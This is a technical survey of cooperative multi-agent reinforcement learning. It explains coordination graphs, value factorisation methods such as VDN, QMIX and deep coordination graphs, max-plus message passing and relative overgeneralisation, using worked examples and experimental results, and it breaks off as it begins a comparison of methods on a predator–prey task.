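# Coordination graphs and learned communication topologies in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

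## Joint action values, coordination graphs and how learning can fail

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a team of agents learns by trial and error to earn a shared reward. The agents might be warehouse robots, traffic lights at neighbouring junctions or soldiers in a computer game. Each agent has its own actions and usually sees only part of the environment, but the reward depends on what all the agents do at once. The number of combined choices grows exponentially with the size of the team, so a learner cannot try them all unless the team is small. One way to address this is to use a coordination graph, a network in which each node is an agent and each edge connects two or more agents whose actions need to be valued jointly. Early methods used a graph designed by a person, while many recent ones learn the graph, or learn which agents should send messages to which.

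The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, described in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024). At each time step the world is in some state, which the agents need not see in full. Each agent receives a private observation and picks an action based on its own history of observations and actions. Their combined choices, the joint action, move the world to a new state and yield a single reward for the team. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Game theorists study the same object as a partially observable stochastic game with a common payoff. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) classes the two as one mathematical tuple under two names.

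Agents with a shared reward have no conflict of interest, but they still have to agree on a joint action. If two joint actions are equally good, agents that choose separately can each carry out their part of a different one. Garrido-Merchán makes this point against the common remark that a shared-payoff game is "just" one big decision problem over joint actions. The remark is correct for a central planner, but it leaves out that separate learners must all choose the same one of the best joint actions.

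### The joint action value and its size

The joint action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected future team reward if the agents take the joint action a in state s and act well afterwards. If the agents know Q, they can in principle act well simply by choosing the joint action with the highest value.

Q-learning is the standard way to estimate Q from experience. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the joint action just taken towards a target, which is the reward received plus γ times the highest estimated value in the next state. In the deep version, a neural network produces the estimates and training reduces the squared gap between estimate and target. The algorithm must search for the best joint action at every update, to compute the target, and also every time the team acts.

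Estimating joint action values and searching them for the best joint action both quickly become unmanageable, even for a fairly small team. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2020) gives the example of eight agents with six actions each. These agents have 6⁸ = 1,679,616 joint actions, and a full table needs a separate value for each of them in every state.

Factorisation means writing Q as a combination of functions that each depend on few agents. The simplest factorisation is a plain sum with one term per agent:

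Q(s, a) ≈ Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂) + … + Qₙ(aₙ)

Value decomposition networks (VDN), which Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017, use this form, with each term also depending on that agent's own history. Amato notes that the terms are strictly utilities rather than values, because only their sum estimates an expected reward. Eight agents with six actions each now need 48 numbers in total, and the search is trivial because the sum is highest when every agent picks the action with its own highest utility.

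A sum is more restrictive than that convenience requires. In QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe at length, a small "mixing" network combines the utilities into Q. The one condition is that raising any agent's utility must never lower the total:

∂Q/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

QMIX enforces this by keeping the mixing network's weights non-negative. Another network sets those weights according to the state, so the mixture can differ from one situation to the next. If each agent picks the action that maximises its own value, the agents together still maximise the joint value. On the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in which each unit is a separate agent, Rashid and colleagues found that QMIX learned faster than VDN and reached higher final performance.

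The original paper, *QMIX* (2018), states that the method cannot exactly represent a value function in which one agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same time step. *MAVEN* (2019) calls such value functions nonmonotonic. They arise in any task where two agents should either both take an action or both refrain from it.

VDN and QMIX both use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm may use any available information, including the true state and every agent's observations. At test time each agent has only its own observations. The sum in VDN and the mixing network in QMIX are needed only to compute the training error, so after training each agent acts using its own utility network alone. The agents' choices are therefore independent of one another once their observations are fixed. Amato traces this scheme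 through the planning literature to work on team decisions in the 1950s and 1960s, and adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has formally defined it. He contrasts it with fully centralised control, where every action can depend on every agent's information, and with fully decentralised learning, where agents never share anything. Methods that allow some messages at test time do not fit neatly into any of these three categories.

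### Coordination graphs

A coordination graph adds terms for groups of agents. With pairs only, the formula is

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ fᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ fᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

where the first sum runs over agents and the second over the edges of the graph. The function fᵢ is agent i's utility, as before. The function fᵢⱼ is a payoff: a small table with an entry for each combination of actions that agents i and j can take. Both also depend on the state, or on the histories of the agents concerned. If every one of the eight agents has an edge to every other, there are 28 edges with 36 entries each, plus 8 × 6 utilities, or 1,056 values in all. That is 22 times as many as VDN needs and about a sixteenth of one per cent of the full table.

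A coordination graph with no edges reduces to VDN, and Rashid and colleagues accordingly describe VDN and QMIX as the degenerate case of a fully disconnected graph. A graph with a single "hyper-edge" joining all the agents gives the full table of joint action values. Other graphs fall between these extremes.

The idea comes from planning, where the model of the world is known in advance and nothing has to be learned. In 2001 Guestrin, Koller and Parr, in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, considered teams whose total value is a sum of local functions and drew an edge between any two agents that had to coordinate directly. Their small example has four agents and the value

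Q = Q₁(a₁, a₂) + Q₂(a₂, a₄) + Q₃(a₁, a₃) + Q₄(a₃, a₄)

They found the best joint action by variable elimination. Agent 4 goes first. Only two of the four functions involve its action, so it only has to find its best action, and the resulting value, for each combination of actions by agents 2 and 3. It passes on this table of values and drops out. The remaining agents do the same in turn until one is left. That agent picks its best action, and the others then look up their best actions in reverse order. The answer is always exact, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the induced width, roughly the largest number of neighbours any step must consider together. A year later, *Context-Specific Multiagent Coordination and Planning with Factored MDPs* (Guestrin et al., 2002) let the pattern of coordination change with the state, so two agents might need to coordinate at one step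 of a plan but not at the next.

Kok and Vlassis (2006), in *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation*, brought coordination graphs into model-free learning, where agents don't know how their actions affect the environment or which rewards they will produce. Their sparse cooperative Q-learning keeps the graph fixed and learns the local functions from experience. Each agent receives its own reward, and the team's reward is the sum, so the learner has some information about each agent's contribution, which later methods often lack. The functions are stored as tables, which limits the method to small problems.

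### Max-plus by hand

With payoffs in the sum, an agent can no longer pick its best action alone, and variable elimination becomes slow on dense graphs. Kok and Vlassis used an alternative called max-plus, which they adapted from algorithms for probabilistic models. Each agent repeatedly sends each neighbour a message, which is a list with one number per action of the receiver:

μᵢⱼ(aⱼ) = max over aᵢ of [ fᵢ(aᵢ) + fᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) + the messages to i from its other neighbours ]

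For each action j might take, the message from i to j gives the most that agent i and the agents whose messages reach j through i can contribute. Each agent then adds its own utility to its incoming messages and picks the action with the highest total.

For example, three agents might form a line, 1–2–3, each with actions 0 and 1 and no individual utilities. The payoff between agents 1 and 2 is 3 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 otherwise. The payoff between agents 2 and 3 is 4 if both choose 1 and 0 otherwise. If agents 1 and 2 considered only the payoff between them, they would both choose 0.

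Agents 1 and 3 have no neighbours other than agent 2, so they can send their messages immediately. Agent 1 does best by matching agent 2's action, which gives a payoff of 3 for action 0 and 2 for action 1. Agent 3's best payoffs are 0 if agent 2 chooses action 0 and 4 if it chooses action 1. Agent 2 adds the payoffs for each of its actions, getting 3 + 0 = 3 for action 0 and 2 + 4 = 6 for action 1, so it chooses action 1.

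Agent 2's own messages carry information from one end of the line to the other. For agent 1's action 0, agent 2 compares choosing 0 (3 from this edge, 0 from agent 3) with choosing 1 (0 from this edge, 4 from agent 3) and sends the larger total, 4. The full set is:

| Message | If the receiver chooses 0 | If the receiver chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 to agent 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent 3 to agent 2 | 0 | 4 |
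| Agent 2 to agent 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Agent 2 to agent 3 | 3 | 6 |

All three agents choose 1, and the team earns 2 + 4 = 6. Agent 1 has received no message from agent 3, but the 6 in its incoming message already includes the 4 that agents 2 and 3 can earn together.

On a graph without cycles, the messages converge after a finite number of rounds, and the resulting joint action is optimal if each agent has a single best action. If there are ties, the agents must announce their choices in an agreed order, which is the agreement problem from the start of this section. On a graph with cycles, an agent's own message eventually returns to it as part of the incoming ones, so the values can grow or oscillate, and neither convergence nor optimality is guaranteed. To address this, Kok and Vlassis subtracted the average from each message and stored the best joint action found so far, and they got near-optimal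 results on random graphs of 15 agents. On the densest of these graphs, where each agent had five actions and about five neighbours, variable elimination took 23.8 seconds on average and max-plus took about 10 milliseconds.

Max-plus runs whenever the team acts, at test time as well as in training, so neighbours in the graph need a working communication channel. Otherwise, each agent needs enough common knowledge to run its own copy of the whole calculation.

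### Relative overgeneralisation

One reason to go beyond VDN, as Böhmer and colleagues explain, is that it may never learn a good joint policy. Its additive value can express any deterministic joint policy by giving each agent's desired action the highest utility. But during learning, agents can avoid a good joint action because each agent's part in it scores badly while the others are still acting at random. This failure is called relative overgeneralisation.

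Their example is two hunters who have cornered a dangerous animal. Let the team earn +10 if both try to catch it, −p if only one does, and 0 if neither does. While exploring, each hunter tries to catch it with probability q, independently of the other.

Now fit an additive value Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂) to these rewards, choosing the utilities that minimise the squared error averaged over the joint actions that turn up. Setting the derivative with respect to Q₁(a₁) to zero gives

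Q₁(a₁) = E[r(a₁, a₂)] − E[Q₂(a₂)]

with both averages taken over the second hunter's random action. The last term is the same whatever the first hunter does, so it drops out when the hunter compares catching with waiting. What remains is the average reward for each:

- Catching brings 10 with probability q and −p with probability 1 − q, so on average 10q − p(1 − q).
- Waiting brings −p with probability q, because the other hunter may attack alone and the team shares the penalty, so on average −pq.

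The difference, catching minus waiting, is 10q − p(1 − 2q). For q below one half it is negative as soon as

p > 10q / (1 − 2q)

With six actions chosen uniformly, q = 1/6 and the threshold is 2.5, so a penalty one quarter the size of the prize is enough to deter the hunters. *UneVEn* (Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) derives the same condition for a general reward. The threshold rises to 10 at q = 1/3 and to 30 at q = 3/7. Once a partner catches at least half the time, no penalty is large enough to cause the failure. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives another version with three actions, where agents receive +3 for choosing A together and −6 for choosing it alone. To avoid the failure, the partner must choose A at least two fifths of the time. Under uniform exploration the partner chooses it only a third of the time, so both agents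 drift towards the inferior actions.

It helps to see how bad the fit is. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, give a closed form for the best additive fit when agents explore independently. For two agents, each utility equals the average reward when that agent takes that action, minus half the overall average reward. With p = 5 and q = 1/6 this comes to about −1.94 for catching and −0.28 for waiting, and the sums are as follows:

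| Joint action | How often it occurs | True value | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both catch | 1 in 36 | 10 | −3.89 |
| One catches | 10 in 36 | −5 | −2.22 |
| Neither catches | 25 in 36 | 0 | −0.56 |

The best joint action is estimated to be the worst, and its error is the largest because exploration rarely produces it. A payoff function for the pair has an entry for each combination of actions, so it can store all the true values exactly. The agents must still occasionally make the joint catch while exploring, but its reward is no longer averaged with those of failed attempts. This is the main reason to add edges, and predator–prey experiments with deep coordination graphs support it.

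The hunters' problem also gets worse as training goes on. Once waiting looks better, they catch only when they explore, so q falls and the threshold falls with it. If exploration declines to 5 per cent of actions, spread evenly over six, then q is about 0.008 and a penalty of 0.085 is enough to keep them waiting. Neither hunter learns to catch, so neither corrects the other, whereas agent 1 on the line 1–2–3 above can recover from a similar mistake. Uniform exploration misleads an additive fit there too. Agent 1 sees an average of 1.5 for action 0 and 1 for action 1, so it chooses 0 and the team earns 4 instead of a possible 6. But agents 2 and 3 both learn to choose 1, and once agent 2 does so more than three fifths of the time, agent 1's average favours 1 as well.

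A monotonic mixture also has this problem. For any positive p, a hunter's best action changes with the partner's action, so QMIX cannot represent the rewards exactly. *MAVEN* notes that this alone does not prove that QMIX learns a bad policy. However, the paper does prove that, for a fixed training budget, more exploration can lower QMIX's chance of learning the optimal action, even though exploration is the usual remedy for a learner stuck on a poor policy.

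The arithmetic is better for explaining the mechanism than for predicting experimental results, because it assumes a single decision, no future value and exact averages. Gupta and colleagues warn that real thresholds can differ considerably from the calculated ones, and theirs did. In a harder hunt, where three agents had to catch the prey at once and failed attempts did not end the episode, VDN failed once the penalty reached somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of the reward.

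Some methods counter this failure without a graph. Gupta and colleagues have the agents learn related tasks with milder penalties alongside the real one, and use the easier tasks to guide exploration towards joint catches. Other methods give more weight to promising joint actions in the fit, or enlarge the class of value functions while still letting each agent maximise alone. Whether a larger class is enough is disputed. Wang and colleagues showed that Q-learning with an additive value can diverge to infinity in a two-state example with uniformly random data, and proved that Q-learning converges to the optimum if the class contains every value function that separate maximisation can handle. Their proof assumes that each round of training finds the best fit in the class. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and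 colleagues, 2026) examines where training goes from a poor starting point. It finds that QPLEX, which has such a complete class, can settle permanently on any of several inferior joint actions. This second result is more worrying in practice, but the two are compatible, since a best fit may exist that gradient descent does not reach.

### Generalisation, and the things called graphs

Relative overgeneralisation is different from generalisation in the ordinary machine-learning sense, and Böhmer and colleagues distinguish the two in a footnote. Generalisation has two meanings in this field.

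Generalisation across joint actions means accurately predicting the value of combinations that the team has rarely or never tried. Small factors make this easier because each of their entries gets data more often. If eight agents choose uniformly among six actions, each entry of a VDN utility gets new data in one trial out of six on average, each entry of a pairwise payoff in one out of 36, and each entry of the full table in one out of 1,679,616. Edges that solve the hunters' problem therefore also slow learning, unless the method pools experience in some other way, such as using one neural network for the payoffs of every pair.

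Transfer means using a trained policy, without retraining, on a graph or team size that was not used in training. Good performance on the training graph and team size implies little about transfer. To support transfer, Böhmer and colleagues divided each of the two sums in the coordination graph formula by its number of terms, so that the scale would not depend on the size of the graph. They left testing transfer to future work.

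The word "graph" causes even more confusion, because researchers use it for at least three objects. In a coordination graph, an edge means that Q has a joint term for those agents. In a communication topology, a link means that one agent can send information to another. In an action dependency graph, an arrow means that one agent sees another's chosen action before choosing its own. Tao and colleagues review value factorisation and communication as separate lines of work, and treat sequential decision-making as part of the second, but note that one method can combine factorisation with communication. Max-plus combines them by construction, since its messages travel along the edges of the coordination graph. Variable elimination can need extra links, because removing an agent may force two of its neighbours to coordinate when they did not have to before. Its final pass is a sequence of decisions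 in which each agent responds to actions already fixed.

Suppose the hunters can exchange observations but must act at the same moment. Each knows more about the animal, but while they explore at random, each still has to guess whether the other will attack. If the second hunter instead sees the first one's move before choosing, it can make the same move, so they can always avoid a lone attack.

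## One-shot games: what pairwise and larger factors can represent

One payoff table can hold every value in the two hunters' game, but in a team of three or more, a sum of pairwise payoffs cannot express every value function. Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues measured how much this limitation matters in one-shot games, where the team picks one joint action, collects a reward and stops (*The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). The value of a joint action is then its reward, so they could check every learned value against the true one. Their 2021 paper, *Analysing factorizations of action-value networks for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning*, extended the experiments to larger teams and factors.

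### The games and the graphs

A factor is a group of agents that share one term in the sum, so an edge between two agents is a factor of size two. The main games have six agents each:

| Game | Actions per agent | Reward to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 2 | The number of agents choosing the less popular action, so at most 3 |
| Platonia Dilemma | 2 | 6 if exactly one agent sends a telegram, otherwise 0 |
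| Climb | 3 | 6 if all choose the first action, 3 if nobody does, otherwise 0 |
| Penalty | 3 | 6 if all choose the first action or all choose the third; 3 if all choose the second; 0 if some but not all choose the second; otherwise −6 |
| Firefighting | 2 | For each burning house, 2 if one agent fights the fire and 3 if two do |
| Aloha | 2 | For each island that sends a radio message, 2 if no neighbouring island sends one, otherwise −1 |

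In Firefighting, seven houses stand in a row and each agent can reach two adjacent ones. Different houses burn in different rounds, so there are 8,192 combinations of fires and joint actions. In Aloha, the islands form a 2×3 grid.

Castellini and colleagues compared VDN, which has only single-agent terms, with a graph of all 15 pairs and a graph of all 20 groups of three. They also tried graphs with fewer factors, made of either disjoint groups or six random overlapping groups. Each factor had its own small neural network, and these networks were trained together to minimise the squared error of their sum. The baseline was a full table, learned by one network with a separate output for every joint action. They trained every method on 100,000 joint actions, sampled uniformly at random, and averaged the results over ten runs.

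A low average error does not guarantee a good decision. They therefore also measured how much reward the team would lose by choosing the joint action with the highest learned value:

| Game | Best possible reward | Loss with single agents (VDN) | Loss with all pairs | Loss with all triples | Loss with full table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 3 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Platonia Dilemma | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
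| Climb | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Penalty | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Aloha | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Where pairs are enough

VDN can learn nothing useful in Dispersion. Both of an agent's actions have the same average reward, so the best additive fit is 2.06 for all 64 joint actions, and the choice among them depends on noise. A pairwise payoff can favour disagreement, and with all 15 pairs the learned values ranked every joint action correctly. Even three disjoint pairs lost no reward, because if the two agents in each pair disagree, the team splits three against three. Three pairs identify only 8 of the 20 best joint actions, but the team needs only one. Two disjoint groups of three lost 0.6 on average, because a group of three cannot split evenly and both groups may have the same majority action.

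In Firefighting, VDN found 700 of the 779 best choices. The model with a factor for every pair of agents found all 779, and its error rounded to 0.00, because at most two agents can reach any house, which makes the reward a sum over pairs. The full table found 656 on average, because it had to learn 8,192 separate values from the same data.

Aloha is harder to represent because an island's message fails in the same way whether one neighbour interferes or three do, so the reward is not a sum over pairs. Using a factor for every pair of agents still identified both of the best joint actions, but ranked only 42 of the 64 joint actions correctly. Using a factor for every triple ranked all 64 correctly but left a mean squared error of 0.07, because the two middle islands have three neighbours each, so their rewards depend on four agents.

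Castellini and colleagues describe random overlapping factors as excellent in both Firefighting and Aloha. Their figures support this for Firefighting, but in Aloha six random pairs lost 4.4 of the possible 6, and six random triples lost 0.8. The choice of edges matters a great deal when there are few of them.

### Where the fit goes wrong

Climb poses the hunters' problem of relative overgeneralisation on a larger scale. The best joint action is one of 729, and if any agent deviates from it the team earns nothing. Fitting the true rewards by least squares gives that joint action a value of −1.2 with single-agent terms, 3.2 with pairs and −0.7 with triples. With pairs, this is the highest fitted value in the game, so the team chooses correctly. With triples, it is well below the 2.6 for joint actions that avoid the first action altogether, so the team chooses wrongly, and the trained networks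 made the same mistake.

Triples can represent everything that pairs can, so they do not fail for lack of capacity. Their extra terms reduce the error on 728 of the joint actions but worsen the estimate for the remaining one, which supplies only 1/729 of the data. The success of pairs looks partly like luck, because the estimate changes so much as the factors grow.

Penalty shows the same conflict between low average error and good decisions. Going from single-agent terms to triples cut the mean squared error from 2.18 to 0.54, but raised the error on the two best joint actions from 63.7 to 82.8. In the 2021 experiments, using all groups of four or five agents gave these two joint actions small positive values, but the safe joint action, worth 3, still had the highest estimated value.

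In the Platonia Dilemma, when the other agents choose at random, an agent earns 0.19 on average by sending a telegram and 0.94 by not sending one. The learned values therefore favour the joint action in which nobody sends, which earns nothing. The best pairwise fit values this joint action at 5.6 and a single telegram at 3.0, and adding three-agent factors changes neither value. Castellini and colleagues recovered the true rewards only with five-agent factors.

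### What larger factors cost

Factoring saves little or nothing in a team of six agents with two actions each. The full table has 64 entries, while all pairs need 60, all triples need 160, and the six factors over five agents need 32 each, or 192 in total. Larger teams save more. For 12 agents with two actions each, pairs need 264 entries, triples 1,760 and the full table 4,096. For 20 agents with five actions each, pairs need 4,750 entries, triples 142,500 and groups of four more than three million.

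Factors with more entries sometimes learn faster. In Dispersion and Firefighting with six agents, larger factors reached their final accuracy with fewer examples than smaller ones, though the full table was slower. But in Dispersion with 12 agents, the factorization using all pairs found all 924 best joint actions, while triples found 774 on average and the full table found 210. Firefighting with nine agents has 524,288 combinations, so the 100,000 examples cover fewer than one in five. Pairs still learned every value, while the full table found only 2,556 of the 17,682 best choices.

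Training the factors together also requires communication, because each update needs the sum of all their outputs. Castellini and colleagues tested an alternative where each factor learns to predict the whole reward by itself, and the predictions are averaged. With single-agent factors, this is ordinary independent learning. In Dispersion, all pairs trained this way still ranked every joint action correctly, although their mean squared error was 0.55, compared with 0.09 under joint training. In Aloha they lost the full 6, and in Climb no graph trained this way found the best joint action. Separate training can therefore be good enough for choosing an action, but it fails in some games where joint training of the same graph succeeds.

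### Parity: a reward that no sum of pairs can match

Let three agents each choose 0 or 1, and let the reward be 1 if an even number of them choose 1, and 0 otherwise. Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Graph Policies*, use this parity reward to prove that pairs are not always enough. Suppose the reward did have a pairwise form:

Q(a₁, a₂, a₃) = c + f₁(a₁) + f₂(a₂) + f₃(a₃) + f₁₂(a₁, a₂) + f₁₃(a₁, a₃) + f₂₃(a₂, a₃)

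Consider the alternating sum of the eight values of Q, where a value gets a plus sign if the number of agents choosing 1 is even and a minus sign if it is odd. This sum is zero because every term on the right leaves out at least one agent. The term f₁₂, for example, is the same whether agent 3 chooses 0 or 1, but the sign changes, so the two copies cancel. Every other term cancels in the same way.

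For parity, the joint actions 000, 011, 101 and 110 each contribute +1 to the alternating sum, and the other four contribute 0. The sum is 4, so no pairwise form exists. The printed proof mistakenly gives 011, 101 and 110 minus signs and gets −2, but its conclusion still holds because any non-zero sum rules out a pairwise form. Fixing the actions of all but three agents at 0 extends the proof to larger teams.

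The three pairwise tables have enough parameters, with 12 numbers for the game's eight values, but they still cannot represent it. Likewise, when Wang and colleagues enlarged the neural networks in VDN and QMIX, neither method could represent the values of a small matrix game.

### Exact values, best actions and learning

In these results, a factorisation may need to represent every value exactly, or only a function that is largest at the right joint action. In either case, training also has to find a suitable function.

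Pairwise factors cannot represent the parity rewards exactly, but they can still make an optimal joint action score highest. If each agent has a utility of 1 for action 0 and 0 for action 1, the sum is highest at 000, which is an even combination and earns the full reward. Uniform sampling does not lead a learner to these utilities, because the best pairwise fit is then ½ for every joint action, and noise again determines the choice.

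Less uniform data can fix this. If agents 2 and 3 each choose 0 nine times in ten, agent 1 earns 0.82 on average from action 0 and 0.18 from action 1, and even VDN can learn that action 0 is better.

Pairwise factors can also represent the best joint actions in the Platonia Dilemma. If the team gets 1 point for each sender and loses 2 for each pair of senders, the total is 0 with no senders, 1 with one, 0 with two and −3 with three, and it keeps falling after that. All six best joint actions share the maximum, so pairwise factors failed in the experiments because they were fitted to the rewards under uniform sampling.

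Castellini and colleagues argue that a method that fails under uniform sampling is very unlikely to do better when the sampling follows a changing policy. They tested this in Dispersion by sampling joint actions with high learned values more often, and the results hardly changed. Dispersion is a weak test because VDN's values there are flat, so its sampling stays close to uniform. They acknowledge that greedy choices could break the tie in the Platonia Dilemma, since the first agent to succeed with a telegram would keep sending one.

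An approximation can also get every value wrong and still lead to the best joint action. Garrido-Merchán gives a two-agent game with a reward of 8 if both agents choose the first action, −12 if they choose differently and 0 if both choose the second. The best additive fit gives 0, −4 and −8 for these cases. Each value is off by 8, but the best joint action still has the highest fitted value.

Such errors are harmless in a one-shot game but not over several steps, because Q-learning uses the value of the best next action in its targets. Rashid and colleagues show this with a two-step game. Agent 1 first chooses between a game that always gives a reward of 7 and one that gives 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The best additive fit to the second game correctly ranks joint B highest but values it at only 6.5, so VDN learned to choose the first game. QMIX represented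 the values accurately and received 8.

### When a pairwise form is exact

In a one-shot game, the reward is a sum of single-agent and pairwise terms exactly when the alternating sum is zero for every choice of three agents, two actions for each of them, and fixed actions for everyone else. Firefighting passes this test. Games whose payoffs are sums over the edges of a graph are known as polymatrix games, and Garrido-Merchán notes that a pairwise value decomposition is exact for them. To represent the reward exactly, a sparse graph must also include every pair whose joint term matters.

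Over several steps, the joint action value has two parts:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward and V(s′) is the best expected future reward from the next state. Q is pairwise only if the total of these two parts can be written as a sum of payoffs over pairs of agents. If the immediate reward is pairwise, then Q is pairwise at the last step and at any step where the actions do not affect the next state. Q is also pairwise at every step if the team consists of separate pairs that share no states or rewards with each other. When agents see only part of the state, each payoff must also depend only on what its own two agents have observed.

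Even when rewards are pairwise, the value function may not be. Suppose the parity of three agents' binary actions determines whether the next state gives a reward of 1 or 0. The reward in each state doesn't depend on the joint action, but the value of the first joint action is γ times the parity, which can't be written as a sum of pairwise terms.

The same can happen even when each agent's action affects only its own state. Suppose three agents each decide whether to prepare for a project, and agent 1 then decides whether to go ahead. Going ahead gives a reward of 1 for each agent that prepared, minus 2. Each term in this reward involves at most two agents, agent 1 and one agent that may have prepared. But the reward for going ahead is positive only if all three prepared, so the value of the first step is γ if they all prepare and 0 otherwise. The alternating sum of these values is −γ, so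 no sum over pairs can represent them.

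## Deep coordination graphs: shared pairwise payoffs in predator–prey and StarCraft

In the one-shot experiments, every factor had its own neural network, so each pair of agents could learn its payoffs only from its own examples. This is a much greater limitation over many time steps, because a pair's payoffs then depend on the situation as well as on the two actions. Böhmer and colleagues addressed this with the deep coordination graph (DCG), which uses the same payoff network for every pair. They describe it as the first coordination graph to scale to the large state and action spaces of modern benchmarks.

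### From observations to a joint action

At each time step, every agent feeds its latest observation, its previous action and its identity number into a recurrent neural network. The network updates a summary of the agent's history, a vector of 64 numbers written hᵢ for agent i. All agents use the same network, but the identity numbers mean they can learn different roles.

Two further layers turn these summaries into values. The first, f, takes hᵢ and outputs a utility for each of agent i's actions. The second, g, takes the summaries of two neighbouring agents and outputs a payoff for each combination of their actions. DCG computes every payoff twice, once with each agent in first place, and averages the results, so the order of the two agents makes no difference. With n agents and |E| edges, the joint action value is

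Q = (1/n) Σᵢ f(aᵢ | hᵢ) + (1/2|E|) Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ [ g(aᵢ, aⱼ | hᵢ, hⱼ) + g(aⱼ, aᵢ | hⱼ, hᵢ) ]

A deep coordination graph with shared pairwise payoffs needs only one more layer than VDN and fewer parameters than QMIX. To choose their actions, the agents run max-plus along the graph's edges for k rounds and take the best joint action found in any round.

Training is ordinary Q-learning. After each episode, the algorithm draws 32 of the last 500 episodes and compares the estimated value of each joint action taken in them with its target. To compute the target, max-plus finds the best next joint action according to the current network, and an older copy of the network, replaced every 200 episodes, estimates that action's value. The algorithm uses the error to adjust f, g and the recurrent network together. Max-plus only selects actions, so no gradient has to pass through it.

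If each agent has m actions, the search takes time of order

O(km(n + m)|E|)

For eight agents with six actions and all 28 edges, m(n + m)|E| is 2,352 per round, compared with 1,679,616 joint actions. With 13 actions per agent it is 7,644, compared with about 816 million. On a full graph, the formula grows with the cube of the team size because the number of edges grows quadratically. But the published pseudocode adds up each agent's incoming messages once per round and reuses the total, so its computation grows only quadratically.

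At test time, neighbours must exchange their summaries to compute payoffs before they can send max-plus messages. On the full graph of eight agents, this takes 56 one-way transfers of 64 numbers, then 56 messages of six numbers in each round of max-plus. *Context-Aware Sparse Deep Coordination Graphs* (2021) calls message passing at every action choice impractical for most applications with limited computing power and bandwidth. Böhmer and colleagues had in mind systems that allow a central or distributed controller, such as power grids, automatic factories and taxi fleets.

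### One joint action, 28 examples

When eight agents act, their joint action contains 28 pairs of actions, one for each edge of the full graph. A network shared by all edges learns from all 28 pairs at each step, whereas a separate network for each edge would learn from only one. If the agents choose uniformly among six actions, a particular pair tries a given combination, such as both catching, once in 36 steps on average, but the 28 pairs together produce it about 0.8 times per step.

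The shared network can therefore predict a high value for a joint catch by a pair that has never made one, provided that some other pair has made one in a similar situation. DCG gets this generalisation across joint actions mainly from sharing the network, since the number of payoffs in the sum is the same with or without sharing.

Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an error bound in which sharing one network among all pairs multiplies the data for the least-tried entry by the number of pairs. The sampling error falls with the square root of the data, so 28 times as much data would cut it by a factor of about 5.3. This estimate is probably optimistic because the pairs in a single time step share agents, so they are not independent examples.

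Sharing would help less if each payoff depended on the whole team's histories, because a pair's situation would then look new whenever a distant agent moved. Restricting the payoff to the two agents' own histories avoids this and keeps the input the same size for any team size, but the payoff then cannot account for anything that only a third agent has observed.

### Low-rank payoffs

Even a shared payoff table can have too many entries. On a StarCraft map with eight enemies, each unit has 13 actions, so g needs 169 outputs. Only the entries for executed action pairs get new data, while the underlying recurrent network keeps changing. Entries that haven't been updated for a long time can then lead max-plus to choose the wrong actions, because it searches for the highest values in the table.

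DCG can instead build the table from K products:

g(aᵢ, aⱼ | hᵢ, hⱼ) = Σₖ uₖ(aᵢ | hᵢ, hⱼ) · vₖ(aⱼ | hᵢ, hⱼ), for k = 1, …, K

Here k counts the products, not the rounds of messages. The network now has 2Km outputs instead of m², which is 26 instead of 169 for 13 actions and K = 1. If K equals the number of actions, the products can express any table. Smaller values of K restrict the table but make each update affect more of its entries. With K = 1, an update to u for one agent's action changes a whole row of the table, and an update to v changes a whole column. In a table for six actions, one executed pair affects 11 of the 36 entries.

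Böhmer and colleagues tried K from 1 to 4 on their predator–prey task, and every value made learning much faster without noticeably hurting the final result. Fewer outputs can't fully explain the speedup, because with six actions K = 3 needs 36 outputs, as many as the full table, and K = 4 needs 48. More frequent updates are a more likely cause.

One product is also enough to represent the two hunters' game with penalty p. Each hunter gets a utility of −p for catching and 0 for waiting, and a product term adds 10 + 2p only if both catch. The sums match the game's payoffs, which are 10 if both catch, −p if only one does, and 0 if neither does.

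### The predator–prey test

The main experiment extends the hunters' problem to eight agents and eight prey on a 10 × 10 grid. An agent can move in four directions, stay still or try to catch an adjacent prey, and it sees only the 5 × 5 area around itself. The prey move at random. If two agents catch a prey together, the team earns 10 and all three leave the grid, so the team can earn at most 40. If an agent attempts a catch alone, the team loses p. An episode ends when no agents remain or after 200 steps.

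Without a penalty, VDN did as well as DCG on the full graph. VDN became unreliable as the penalty rose, and it failed completely at penalties of 1.5 or more. The earlier two-hunter calculation gave a threshold of 2.5 under uniform exploration. A threshold of 1.5 corresponds to a partner who joins in 11.5 per cent of the time, which seems plausible on a grid, where the partner is often not next to the same prey.

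Böhmer and colleagues compared a wider range of methods at a penalty of 2:

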